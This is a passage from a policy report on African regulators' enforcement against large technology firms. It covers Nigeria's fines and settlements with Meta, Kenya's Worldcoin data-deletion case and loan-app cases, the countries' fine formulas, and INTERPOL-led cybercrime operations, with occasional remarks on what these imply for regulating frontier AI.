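The tribunal's deadline for payment passed on 24 June 2025. WhatsApp had said in April that it would apply for a stay of the order and appeal again, according to Nairametrics (2025), a Nigerian business news site. In early July, Obia wrote that Meta had not complied. When Techpoint Africa (2025) asked about the money two months after the deadline, the FCCPC had no update and Meta didn't reply.

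In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the agency after losing its first appeal. Meta would have had little reason to negotiate if it had already paid, so the fine was almost certainly still outstanding nearly fifteen months after the deadline. Neither side appears to have announced a payment since.

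The tribunal upheld every conduct order except Order 7. One of the remaining orders requires a screen where users can accept or refuse sharing additional data with WhatsApp's affiliated companies. Both Nigerian agencies must approve the screen in advance. But in July 2025, the January 2021 policy still applied to WhatsApp users outside Europe and the United Kingdom, including those in Nigeria. A settlement could now weaken the orders as well as reduce the fine.

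The FCCPC therefore noticed the breach, proved it and won the first appeal, but has had trouble collecting. Ireland has the same trouble even though the companies have their European headquarters there. Nigeria has less to seize, though Meta has a Nigerian subsidiary.

### The NDPC's secret settlement

The NDPC's eight orders of February 2025 were ambitious. Meta had to get express consent before using personal data for targeted advertising, stop sending data abroad without approval, and stop collecting data about people who didn't use its services. It also had to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and Nigeria's democratic development.

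Meta went to the Federal High Court in Abuja, arguing that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing. In March the judge declined to suspend the orders while the case went on. The NDPC argued that the court had no jurisdiction. A ruling was due on 3 October, but that day the two sides announced they had agreed to settle. They signed the terms on 30 October, and the judge adopted them as a judgment on 3 November.

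The terms were not public until Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, obtained certified copies of the court papers and reported on them in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026). The NDPC gave up the fine and all eight orders, and promised not to start new proceedings over the same matters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay the NDPC's lawyers and to "use its best endeavours" to keep improving its safeguards. The settlement replaced the ban on unapproved transfers with a general reference to safeguards for sending data abroad, and included no equivalent for several of the orders. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told the newspaper that Nigerian law already required what Meta had promised.

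The NDPC disputes that it waived the fine. Its spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, said Meta had paid part of the money to the government and the rest had gone into joint projects, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. The projects include awareness campaigns on Facebook in early 2026 and a translation of the data protection law into local languages. The NDPC has not disclosed how much Meta paid. In June 2026 it launched a two-year programme of training, research and public education, which Meta had agreed to support in the settlement (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026).

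A cash payment is hard to reconcile with the published terms, which require Meta to pay only legal fees. PPC Land called the case a $32.8 million settlement, but the terms it quotes set aside the orders that imposed that sum. The NDPC's account of the projects is more plausible, because the terms also mention "specific remedial considerations", a phrase vague enough to include them. So Meta probably gave Nigeria something beyond legal fees, but outsiders can't tell whether it was worth thousands of dollars or millions. Through the programme, the NDPC also now relies on a company it supervises to support some of its training and research.

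The NDPC's case broke down when the agency had to defend its orders in court. Dosekun attributes this to the agency's wish "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", and its preference for correcting breaches over collecting fines. The agency may also have feared losing. In June 2026 another judge struck down a 60 billion naira (about $37.5 million) penalty that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Meta's local subsidiary. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, which was also Meta's complaint about the NDPC.

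But the NDPC had a real chance of winning. The FCCPC had defeated a similar complaint six months earlier. According to Launch Base Africa's *Brinkmanship and Secrecy*, the ruling due on 3 October concerned the NDPC's objection to the lawsuit, so the agency could have won outright that day. WeeTracker's *Secret Meta Deal Saw Nigeria Waive USD 32.8 M Fine* (2026) reports that an association of privacy lawyers has since threatened to sue, arguing that the NDPC had no legal power to negotiate away the fine.

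Secrecy weakened the settlement as a deterrent. A company considering a similar breach can't learn what the breach cost Meta, but it can see that the $32.8 million penalty was negotiable. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology policy at a Nigerian journalism centre, fears that other large companies will now expect to negotiate too. She also sees some value in a Nigerian agency getting any commitments from a company of Meta's size.

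The settlement didn't stop a legal rights group and five individuals from bringing their own case over the same advertising practices. On 25 September 2026, a Lagos judge ruled that Meta had no lawful basis for profiling them. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they had asked for $200 million. The judge also gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit showing that its Nigerian operations complied with the law. The case took about eight months from filing to judgment and produced a firmer order on consent than the one the NDPC has kept, though Meta can appeal.

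### The threat to leave

In May 2025 the BBC reported on court filings in which Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. According to Nairametrics, the company cited "unrealistic" demands and nearly $290 million in fines from the two agencies and the advertising regulator. The FCCPC called this blackmail and named four countries, including India and France, where it said Meta had accepted penalties without threatening to leave (National Daily). But Obia mentions that Meta had earlier made a similar threat in Europe, over rules on data transfers.

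The threat was probably not very credible. Obia puts Meta's Nigerian audience at 51.2 million people on Facebook and 51 million on WhatsApp, and all the services stayed online after the deadline. The $220 million fine is less than half a day of Meta's worldwide advertising revenue, at the rate PPC Land gives for late 2025. But Nigeria accounts for only a small part of that revenue, so the fine would matter more in deciding whether to stay there. Meta may also care more about the conduct orders than the fine, because other countries could demand whatever it concedes to Nigeria.

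Nigeria could in turn threaten to block the services. It blocked Twitter in 2021 and lifted the ban on several conditions, including that the company open an office in the country. Obia says that Twitter never opened one and suffered no consequences. Blocking WhatsApp would cut off tens of millions of Nigerians from an app they use every day, and give officials a dangerous power over what people can say to each other. A ban works best as leverage when it harms the company a lot and the public little, and blocking WhatsApp would do nearly the opposite. An AI model with few Nigerian users would be easier to block, but its developer would also lose less.

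Political backing doesn't explain the difference between the two cases very well. President Bola Tinubu's government has supported action against technology companies, and a July 2026 presidential directive led the FCCPC to open another investigation into Meta, Alphabet and X, this time over their use of news content (Ncube (2026), in *Nigeria Media Probe Targets Google, Meta, X Over Pay*). But a government can support a new investigation more easily than it can risk losing WhatsApp over an earlier one. It isn't publicly known whether ministers pressed either agency to settle.

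### South Africa's smaller fine

South Africa's Information Regulator challenged the same WhatsApp policy with a similar argument. In September 2024, after a long investigation, it accused WhatsApp of breaking seven sections of the country's data protection law. It argued that South Africans should get the European policy because their law resembled Europe's. The largest fine available was 10 million rand (about $550,000), one four-hundredth of the FCCPC's penalty, although executives could in theory also go to prison for up to ten years.

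WhatsApp went to court and then settled in November 2025. Launch Base Africa reports that WhatsApp agreed to improve the information it gives South African users but hasn't said publicly how. People who reject the new terms can keep using the app but may lose some features. This result is modest, but Nigeria's far larger fine has so far produced no greater visible change. The size of a penalty seems to matter less when the company doubts it will ever have to pay. A court that adopts a settlement doesn't normally decide the underlying dispute, so Launch Base Africa may overstate the result when it says the regulator established that "take it or leave it" policies violate South African law.

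### What more engineers would have changed

Better engineers could have strengthened the FCCPC's finding on excessive data, but the tribunal upheld the agency's findings anyway. By the time of the ruling, the probabilities of detection and proof in the deterrence formula were already high, but the probability of collection was still low. The NDPC gave up its orders in a dispute about procedure and jurisdiction, where it needed good lawyers and the confidence to wait for a judge to rule. In both cases, the agencies seem to have lacked leverage and legal stamina more than technical skill.

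Technical skill would matter more if the agencies tried to enforce their conduct orders. An official can see whether WhatsApp has added a consent screen, but only an engineer with access to Meta's systems can check that data transfers stop when a user refuses. WhatsApp had suggested that the FCCPC's demands would make the service technically impossible to provide in Nigeria or anywhere else (Techpoint Africa's *FCCPC asserts its orders against WhatsApp are based on legitimate concerns*). The European policy gives reason to doubt that claim where the orders ask for the same protections, but where they go further, the agency needs someone who can judge whether compliance is technically possible. The NDPC's order to assess the effects of Meta's algorithms would have raised a similar difficulty.

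Regulators of frontier AI could make the same comparison with Europe. If a developer gives Europeans a way to complain, a summary of its training data or quick notice of serious incidents, Nigeria can ask for the same, and a lawyer can check whether the developer provides it. This comparison won't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because that danger doesn't appear in a privacy policy and Nigerians and Europeans may well be using the same model.

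The two cases may also make skill look less important than it is. Both involve the same company in the same country, and the agencies could prove their main points from documents. Any breaches that Nigerian regulators lacked the skill to detect would never have become cases.

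## Kenya: Worldcoin and the loan apps

Kenya's data protection authority has had to check whether a foreign technology company obeyed a court order, which the Nigerian agencies haven't yet had to do. The company had scanned the eyes of about 350,000 people for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and identity project that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded in 2019. A judge ordered the company to delete the data, and Kenyan officials travelled to Germany to watch the deletion.

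Worldcoin lets people prove online that they are human and have registered only once. A camera called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a string of zeros and ones, called an iris code. The system compares each new code with every code on file and rejects a match, so it must keep a record of every user's iris, which can't be replaced after a leak the way a password can.

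### The certificate of September 2022

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) noticed the project long before most Kenyans did. By its own account in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), it discovered in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity, the American company behind Worldcoin, was collecting sensitive data from Kenyans and sending it abroad. In June the company submitted an impact assessment, which Kenyan law requires before any processing that could seriously endanger people's rights. Officials objected that the legal grounds and the contracts between the companies involved were unclear, and that the consent to send data abroad might not be valid. On 23 June they told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis, whichever came later.

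On 14 September the company's lawyers emailed the ODPC to say that their clients would go ahead. The 60 days had passed by then, but the company still hadn't given a legal basis that the ODPC accepted. The ODPC registered the company's German subsidiary as a data controller, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and dated the certificate 15 September. The American parent got its own certificate in April 2023.

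The ODPC had held up these applications over proof of turnover and missing accounts. Its staff seem to have treated registration as paperwork, separate from their correspondence about whether the scanning was legal. Nation's *Why court ordered WorldCoin to delete Kenyans’ biometric data* reports that the civil society groups that later sued argued that the ODPC had issued the certificate without due diligence. Justice Kanyi Kimondo had already reached the same conclusion in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024). He wrote that the certificate became the foundation for collecting the data, and he called its later cancellation "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence".

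The ODPC's officials had identified the main legal faults three months before they issued the registration certificate, so its negligence was not due to a lack of expertise. The episode also shows that registration can do harm, since few people queuing for a scan would have known that it didn't mean approval.

### Mass scanning and suspension

On 30 May 2023 the ODPC ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data. They replied in June that they had a lawful basis. In late July Worldcoin launched its currency, and large crowds formed at shopping malls and at Nairobi's main convention centre, where anyone who agreed to a scan received 25 tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, later told MPs that her office hadn't known about the scanning at the convention centre until it became public. Nation's *You've failed Kenyans, MPs tell Data Commissioner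 Immaculate Kassait over Worldcoin saga* describes the committee as shocked. The ODPC's estimate of 350,000 people comes from the same hearings, which The Star (2023) also covered.

The government suspended the project on 2 August. The suspension was easy to enforce because an Orb needs an operator and a physical site, and anyone could see the queues. On 14 August a court barred the company from collecting more data or altering the data it had, and on 5 September the ODPC cancelled both certificates.

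By then the data was outside Kenya. In a letter of 1 September, the company's chief legal officer wrote that the iris codes were in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa. The Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body not registered in Kenya, controlled both. Justice Kimondo ordered the companies to preserve the data while investigations continued, but the ODPC had no direct way to reach it.

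### Papers that decided the case

The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, sued in August 2023 together with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations. The ODPC was formally a defendant but supported most of their case. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled for the groups on 5 May 2025, mainly on the grounds of the impact assessment, the registrations and the consent.

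The company filed an impact assessment in June 2022, and the ODPC found it inadequate. News reports usually describe the assessment as missing, and the judge wrote that the companies had failed to conduct one. Her order applies either way because it forbids processing with an inadequate assessment as well as with none.

The two Tools for Humanity companies started collecting data before they registered. Neither the Worldcoin Foundation, nor a related company in the British Virgin Islands, nor a local marketing agent had registered, although the Foundation had applied in July 2023. Officials could establish this from their own register.

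The consent was invalid partly because the company paid for it with tokens, which the judge thought poor people might find irresistible. The company also asked users to consent once to many uses, including training AI models on pictures of their eyes, although Kenyan regulations require specific consent for each use. Government investigators found that some Worldcoin staff had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf.

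The evidence was mostly a form, a register, an advertised reward and the company's letters, so nobody had to take an Orb apart. The judge also found that the company had sent the data abroad unlawfully, because it hadn't shown that it met the conditions for doing so. As in the FCCPC's case against WhatsApp, it helped the regulator a good deal that the law required the company to justify its conduct.

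The judge ordered the companies to erase the data within seven days under the ODPC's supervision. The ODPC's enforcement notice of September 2023 had focused on clearer consent and better conduct by Orb operators, so the deletion was largely due to the groups that sued. The judge imposed no fine, and each side paid its own costs. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) reports that prosecutors had closed the criminal investigation months earlier.

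### What officials could verify in Germany

The process took several months instead of seven days. Nation's *Worldcoin* dates the officials' trip to Germany to November 2025, and the ODPC announced on 20 January 2026 that the company had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyan citizens. TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data* adds that a "comprehensive compliance audit" verified this, but doesn't describe how the auditors worked.

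The company's earlier statements are hard to reconcile with this account. Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World* reports that in May 2025 the Kenyan government disclosed an affidavit in which the company said it had deleted the Kenyan data in 2023. If so, there should have been nothing left for officials to watch in November 2025. Depending on when in 2023 it deleted the data, the company may also have broken the August 2023 court order not to lose or modify it. The statements may cover different data, such as images in one and iris codes in the other.

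The data's location is also unclear. Nation reports that it was on servers in Germany, a country the company's 2023 letter didn't list. Perhaps the company had moved the data, or perhaps the officials watched engineers in Germany erase files on servers elsewhere.

An official standing beside an engineer can see how many records a database holds before and after a deletion, but won't know about a backup or a contractor's copy unless somebody mentions it. To rule those out, the official needs a complete list of the systems that ever held the data, and the company supplies that list. The consent form also allowed the company to train neural networks on the images, and deleting a photograph doesn't remove what a network has already learned from it.

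Even a much better placed regulator had similar trouble. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) supervises Worldcoin for the EU because the Foundation's European subsidiary is in Bavaria. Its inspectors visited two of the Worldcoin companies in September 2023 and worked through the mathematics of the iris code. But in a December 2024 decision the authority still couldn't confirm the company's claim that it had stopped storing and using the codes. It ordered the company to erase them as a precaution, with a penalty of €50,000 for failing to do so. It also relied partly on the company's own word, ordering it to confirm the erasure in writing or face a €5,000 penalty.

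Part of the difficulty is a change the company made in May 2024, when it said it had deleted all whole iris codes. It now splits each code into pieces, called shares, which different organisations hold. The system can still compare a new iris with the shares, but the company says it can no longer put a code back together. It argues that the shares aren't personal data and that it has no duty to delete them. The Bavarian authority disagreed and ordered it to erase the shares too, leaving a detailed technical examination for later. If the company split any Kenyan codes before deleting them, it could, by its own reading, honestly promise to delete all biometric data while still keeping the shares.

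Officials would not have needed many engineers to test whether the data had been deleted, because the system rejects anyone it has seen before. They could have asked a few dozen Kenyans who registered in 2023 to try to register again. If the Orb had accepted them as new, their codes and shares were probably gone from the live system. If it had rejected them, some of their data remained. The test would not find backups, and it would probably have needed the judge's permission, since her order restricts any new scanning of Kenyans.

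The company probably did delete the data, at least from its live system. It had reported 10 million sign-ups worldwide by early 2025, so it has little use for 350,000 old codes, and it wants to return to Kenya. The Katiba Institute, which had good reason to be suspicious, has accepted that the company complied in full, though none of this proves the deletion. The company also lost little by obeying the order, which may explain why Kenya got further with Worldcoin than Nigeria has with its fines on Meta.

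### Loan apps and their victims' phones

Much of the ODPC's caseload concerns apps that lend small sums by phone. Some of these apps copied borrowers' contacts, and lenders shamed late payers by messaging their friends, relatives or employers. Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, report that the ODPC received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, of which 54 percent concerned digital lending. The ODPC audited 40 lenders and issued at least three penalty notices and five enforcement notices.

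One of the ODPC's penalties was a fine of 2,975,000 shillings, or about $20,000, for Mulla Pride, a lender that drew six complaints within 40 days. The people who complained hadn't borrowed from it, but had received a barrage of calls and texts demanding that they repay loans made to people they didn't know, with threats that the harassment would get worse.

These cases suit a regulator with few specialists. The victims notice the breach themselves, and the proof is on their phones. Auditing how an app copies contacts takes some technical skill, but the ODPC can punish a lender for an abusive message without such an audit.

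It can be harder to show who sent the message. Juma and Faturoti describe a Nigerian borrower whose lender got into his phone after he defaulted and sent confidential information about him to other people. When Nigeria's data protection commission called the firm to a meeting, it denied being a lender or having any connection with the phone numbers. To rebut that, an investigator needs records from banks and phone companies. Getting them is ordinary detective work, but it takes time and legal powers.

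### From a list of lenders to removal from Google's store

The Central Bank of Kenya licenses these lenders, under a 2021 amendment to its governing law and regulations that followed in 2022. The ODPC registers them as users of personal data and handles complaints about them. Juma and Faturoti write that the ODPC approved at least 32 lenders from over 400 applications, but that figure appears to be an early count of the bank's licences. In Nigeria, the competition agency, the FCCPC, approves lenders. Juma and Faturoti count about 203 approved lenders there by the end of 2023, with another 38 conditionally approved and 47 delisted.

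A list of approved lenders does little by itself to stop an unapproved app whose owners may be abroad. The lists became much more effective when Google changed the rules of its Play Store, where most Android users get their apps. Since 2023 Google has required anyone offering personal loans through the store in Kenya to submit a copy of a Central Bank licence. In Nigeria it requires an approval letter from the FCCPC. An app without the required document can't stay in the store.

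This makes Google a gatekeeper, a private firm that can shut others out of a market. The regulator decides which lenders to approve, and Google shuts out the others without a trial, an appeal or a fine to collect. In the deterrence formula, the lender stands to lose its main route to new customers, and the chance of losing it no longer depends on whether Kenyan officials can find its owners. Google's staff need only check a document. Google also barred loan apps from reading a phone's contacts, which directly limits the shaming, and no Kenyan official has to monitor that ban.

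The arrangement hurts some honest lenders. If the Central Bank had licensed only 32 of more than 400 applicants, some of the rest were surely decent firms still waiting. Slow licensing does more harm when Google uses the list of licensed lenders to decide which apps to allow. Google can also change its rules whenever it likes, and a government can hardly use Google's store to discipline Google. The FCCPC depends on Google to keep out illegal lenders while investigating its parent, Alphabet.

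Lenders have found ways around removal from the app store. They can text customers a link that installs the app directly on an Android phone, and some have come back under a new name or presented a loan app as something else. Removal also doesn't normally delete the app from the phones of people who already have it, and the lender holds those people's contacts. Nigeria's 47 delistings are therefore weak evidence of how many lenders stopped lending.

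A lender that evades the rule by operating outside the store still loses everyone who searches there for a loan, and new customers have to click past security warnings. The rule probably reduces the number of victims even when some lenders evade it, which makes it a fair example of graceful degradation. It works less well for products that people are determined to get, which will matter for AI models.

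Uganda imprisoned the director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026), citing a study by the payments company Yellow Card, reports that this was the country's first criminal conviction under data protection law, in July 2025. A lender can drop its name and open another company, but not easily while its director is in prison. One conviction doesn't show that Uganda can do this regularly, and the threat of prison only works on people its police can reach, so it would frighten a local lender far more than the head of a foreign AI developer.

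### One word in the fine formula

Kenya's law sets the maximum fine at 5 million shillings or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Nigeria's sets it at 10 million naira or 2 percent of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher, for organisations it classes as being of major importance. A large firm can therefore face a much larger fine in Nigeria, where the maximum rises with revenue.

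| Annual turnover, in local currency | Maximum fine in Kenya | Share of turnover | Maximum fine in Nigeria | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 10 million | 10% |
| 500 million | 5 million | 1% | 10 million | 2% |
| 10 billion | 5 million | 0.05% | 200 million | 2% |
| 100 billion | 5 million | 0.005% | 2 billion | 2% |

Kenya can fine the firm in the last row no more than 5 million shillings (about $39,000), because the lower figure applies and 1 percent of the firm's turnover would be 1 billion. Nigeria can fine its counterpart up to 2 billion naira (about $1.25 million). A shilling is worth more than a naira, so it is fairer to compare the fines as shares of turnover, and Nigeria's maximum share is 400 times as large.

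Juma and Faturoti suggest that Kenya's legislators may have wanted to protect small businesses, but object that the result favours large ones. The arithmetic supports them, because the limit of 1 percent of turnover already protects small firms, and the cap of 5 million shillings lowers the fine only for companies with a turnover above 500 million. Juma and Faturoti fear that such companies will treat fines as an operating cost, and propose a daily fine for continuing breaches.

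Another gap is that a young technology firm living on investors' money can escape a fine based on turnover, unless the law also sets a minimum, as Nigeria's does. In September 2022 Worldcoin's lawyers told the ODPC that the German company had no revenue yet, so a fine of 1 percent of its turnover would have been zero. Even the full 5 million shillings would have come to about 14 shillings for each person scanned, while the company was paying each of them tokens worth 7,000 shillings.

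Compensation for victims could make up for small fines, but the ODPC's power to award it is now in doubt. In November 2026 a High Court judge set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings against a clinic over a security camera, because the clinic hadn't had a proper hearing. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge also said the law gives the ODPC no express power to decide damages. The order about the camera stands, and the complaint returns to the ODPC in January 2027.

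### Kenya's many small cases and Nigeria's few large ones

Juma and Faturoti conclude that Kenya has made measurable progress in enforcement while Nigeria is still struggling with the basics, though they prefer Nigeria's formula for fines. Kenya's ODPC commits to resolving complaints within 90 days. Nigeria's commission promises a decision within 45 days of a preliminary meeting with the parties, but sets no deadline for that meeting. In 2023 the ODPC issued more decisions than any other data protection authority in Africa and imposed about $124,700 in fines. WeeTracker reports that Nigeria's commission has fined the broadcaster MultiChoice $500,000.

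Under the deterrence formula, Kenya has a good chance of catching and proving a simple breach but can impose only a small penalty. Nigeria can impose a large penalty but has struggled to collect from a rich opponent, as Meta's settlement showed. The Kenyan approach probably deters a loan app with a modest turnover better, because a likely fine of $20,000 can exceed what the firm gains by harassing people. For a multinational, the largest fine Kenya can impose is trivial, so the ODPC has to rely on suspensions and court orders.

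Juma and Faturoti recommend more independence, more public education and stronger technical capacity for both authorities. Kassait agrees about technical capacity. As she prepared to leave office in November 2026, she said that reliance on foreign platforms and limited technical capacity at home weakened Kenya in negotiations with global companies (allAfrica, 2026, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*). The president's nominee to succeed her, Lydia Chelagat, still has to pass vetting in the National Assembly (Ngugi, 2026, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*). Engineers would help the commissioner's office check the next deletion, but the assembly could raise the maximum fine on the largest firm in the table from 5 million shillings to 1 billion by changing "lower" to "higher" in the Data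 Protection Act.

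## Cybercrime law in Africa: borrowed investigators and easier targets

Kenya's data protection officials could often prove a breach from a form or a threatening text message, but police investigating a computer intrusion have to recover traces from machines, get records from companies in other countries and show who was behind the attack. Most African countries now have cybercrime laws, but many of their police units have only a handful of people for this work. They have coped partly by relying on foreign expertise. In Nigeria, police and prosecutors have also used the cybercrime law against journalists, whose cases need almost no forensic work.

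### What an intrusion case requires

In *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, describes an $8.6 million card fraud in Kenya. The thieves altered a banking system's security protocol and ran scripts that took the money. They sent it to companies in the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and China, and then on to firms that trade digital assets in several jurisdictions. Police had made nearly two dozen arrests by November 2024.

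To convict the organisers of such a fraud, investigators have to copy the bank's systems without changing anything, then work out from the copies what the scripts did. A defence lawyer can attack any careless step in this work, which is called digital forensics. The investigators also need account records from companies in each country the money passed through. A prosecutor then has to explain the evidence to a judge who can follow it.

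Forensic skill can't shorten the legal and administrative delays in getting evidence. Investigators usually get foreign records through mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one government asks another for evidence. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) attributes delays to paperwork and uncertainty about whom to contact. Police also lack clear legal channels for requesting data from Meta, TikTok and other platforms. Phone companies in their own countries often require a court order, which can take weeks, before releasing records of SIM swaps, in which a thief moves a victim's number to a new card.

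### What police told INTERPOL

In June 2025, INTERPOL (2025) announced that 90 percent of African countries needed "significant improvement" in law enforcement or prosecution capacity. Other accounts of the survey say "some or significant" improvement, which is probably right, because the questionnaire apparently offered both answers. The same announcement says that 89 percent needed "significant" or "some" improvement in working with companies. It also says that 95 percent reported inadequate training, tight resources and a lack of specialised tools, and that only 29 percent had a digital evidence repository.

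The 2026 report draws on answers from 36 of the 49 African countries that INTERPOL surveyed. Of the 36, 94 percent lacked sufficient forensic tools, and 78 percent reported inadequate budgets, equipment and specialist staff. Only 17 percent had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten. Cross-border cooperation was the top obstacle to successful investigations for 89 percent. The report says that online scam cases "often collapse before trial", but gives no figure.

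Police forces know whether they own forensic software, so their answers are good evidence of what they lack. They are weaker evidence of how much the shortages matter, because agencies that want funding have a reason to stress their needs. Some of the private companies that contributed data to the report sell security products, so they also gain if governments buy more. But the police answers weren't all negative, since 61 percent rated their country's legal framework satisfactory or better. The 13 countries that didn't answer may be worse off than the rest, or may have ignored the questionnaire. Only case records could show how many prosecutions fail for lack of skill, and INTERPOL is still urging national units to track how many cases they resolve and how much of their evidence courts admit.

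INTERPOL also appears to misinterpret some of its own figures. The 2026 report says that AI played some part in 55 percent of cybercrime cases, made up of 47 percent "occasionally" and 8 percent "frequently". Those answers describe how often a respondent sees AI in use, so 55 percent is almost certainly the share of respondents who see it at least occasionally. INTERPOL (2026) nevertheless told the press that AI was enabling 55 percent of reported cybercrimes. The report also says that 44 percent of countries saw some or significant improvement in cooperation with companies, down from 89 percent in 2025. But the 89 percent were countries that *needed* improvement, so the comparison is meaningless.

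### How Operation Serengeti borrows skill

INTERPOL has five specialist cybercrime officers for all 54 African countries. One of them, Lauren M., explains in INTERPOL's *Building trust to fight cybercrime in Africa* how they make up for their small number. In a case in Côte d'Ivoire, the security company Group-IB noticed fraudulent emails spreading malware to banks and mobile money services. INTERPOL worked on the case with Group-IB and the Ivorian police, and the United States Secret Service and other companies provided intelligence. The investigation led to the arrest of a key suspect in OPERA1ER, a gang that investigators believe attacked targets in 15 countries.

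Operation Serengeti uses the same method on a larger scale. Police in 19 African countries took part in September and October 2024. They sent INTERPOL information about their open cases, and its analysts produced 65 reports to direct them to the most important suspects. Companies helped with the analysis and gave technical support on site and remotely.

The next round, Serengeti 2.0, ran from June to August 2025 with 18 African countries and the United Kingdom. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) lists nine outside partners. Before the raids, these partners supplied suspicious internet addresses and the locations of servers that criminals used to control infected machines. Investigators attended workshops on tracing cryptocurrency, analysing ransomware and searching public sources. The British government paid for the programme.

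Local police contributed the power to enter buildings and arrest the people inside, which no foreign analyst has. The evidence they found was often easy to recognise. In Senegal in 2024, officers searching the flat of suspects in a $6 million Ponzi scheme found more than 900 SIM cards. In Angola in 2025, police shut down 25 illegal cryptocurrency mines and confiscated 45 illicit power stations.

In the deterrence formula, outside partners mainly raise the chance of detection. They can also help with proof by training investigators, but a local prosecutor still has to persuade a local judge. The Council of Europe and the EU have run courses on electronic evidence in several African countries, which should help with proof, though more slowly.

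A country short of AI specialists could also rely on leads from outsiders, much as medicines regulators already use each other's assessments. But Group-IB has no reason to protect a gang that attacks banks, while many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that sells it. An AI regulator would have to get its leads from foreign testing institutes, independent researchers or whistleblowers, and there are far fewer of these than cybersecurity firms.

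### Arrests, money and convictions

INTERPOL publishes arrests and recoveries for its African operations, but it has given no figures for convictions.

| Operation | Arrests | Money recovered | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti, 2024 | 1,006 | No figure | No figure |
| Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | 1,209 | $97.4 million | No figure |
| Contender 3.0, 2025 | 260 | $105,000 or $2.8 million | No figure |
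| Sentinel, 2025 | 574 | About $3 million | No figure |
| Red Card 2.0, 2025–26 | 651 | Over $4.3 million | No figure |

The figures for the last two operations come from INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025) and *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026). For Contender, the lower sum comes from Lauren M. and the higher one from the 2026 report.

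The 2026 report also gives only 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0. The original figure of 1,209 is more credible, because Lauren M. also put the number above 1,200. INTERPOL seems to have used the wrong figure in its August 2026 announcement, which credits the four later operations with "more than 1,500 arrests". Their arrests add up to 1,605 if Serengeti 2.0 led to 120, and 2,694 if it led to 1,209.

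The $193 million that INTERPOL cited in 2024 was the amount victims had lost. The $97.4 million from Serengeti 2.0 was recovered, but it far exceeds the other operations' results and may include property as well as cash. Angola alone seized equipment worth more than $37 million, which its government plans to use to power poor areas. In Zambia, police identified 65,000 people who had lost about $300 million to a fake investment scheme. They arrested 15 suspects and were still looking for collaborators overseas.

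Some Nigerian cases outside these operations can be traced to a conviction. The Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's main anti-fraud agency, arrested 93 people at a hotel in Ogun State. EFCC's *Sting operation at OOPL* (2025) reports that a Lagos judge convicted and sentenced four of them on 15 August 2025. All four had pleaded guilty to impersonation and internet fraud, according to TVC News' *Court jails four for internet fraud from Obasanjo library arrest in Lagos*. In a bigger raid in December 2024, the EFCC arrested 792 people in one Lagos building, including 193 foreigners. Arise News reported that some of the foreigners later changed their pleas to guilty under a deal with the agency. One judge sentenced five people and a company on charges that included identity theft and cyberterrorism.

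The EFCC filed 10,525 court cases and secured 7,503 convictions between October 2023 and September 2025, according to *Financial crime enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. These totals cover all the agency's work, including corruption cases, so they don't show how it fares against hackers.

A guilty plea spares the prosecutor from proving how a suspect got into a system or where the money went. A small agency can sensibly concentrate on cases like this, much as Kenya's data protection office does with abusive lenders. These cases have real victims, and a conviction for impersonation may stop someone who has robbed dozens of people. But the agency may mostly catch the people who send the messages, while those who wrote the malware or moved the money stay free.

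### Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act

Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 covers hacking, identity theft and online fraud, and Section 24 also makes it a crime to send certain messages. Its original first subsection banned using a computer to send anything "grossly offensive", or anything the sender knew to be false and sent to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety". An offender faced up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 7 million naira, or both. Subsection 24(2)(a) covers bullying, threatening or harassing someone in a way that puts a person in fear of death, violence or injury. The penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of at least 25 million naira (about $18,400), or both.

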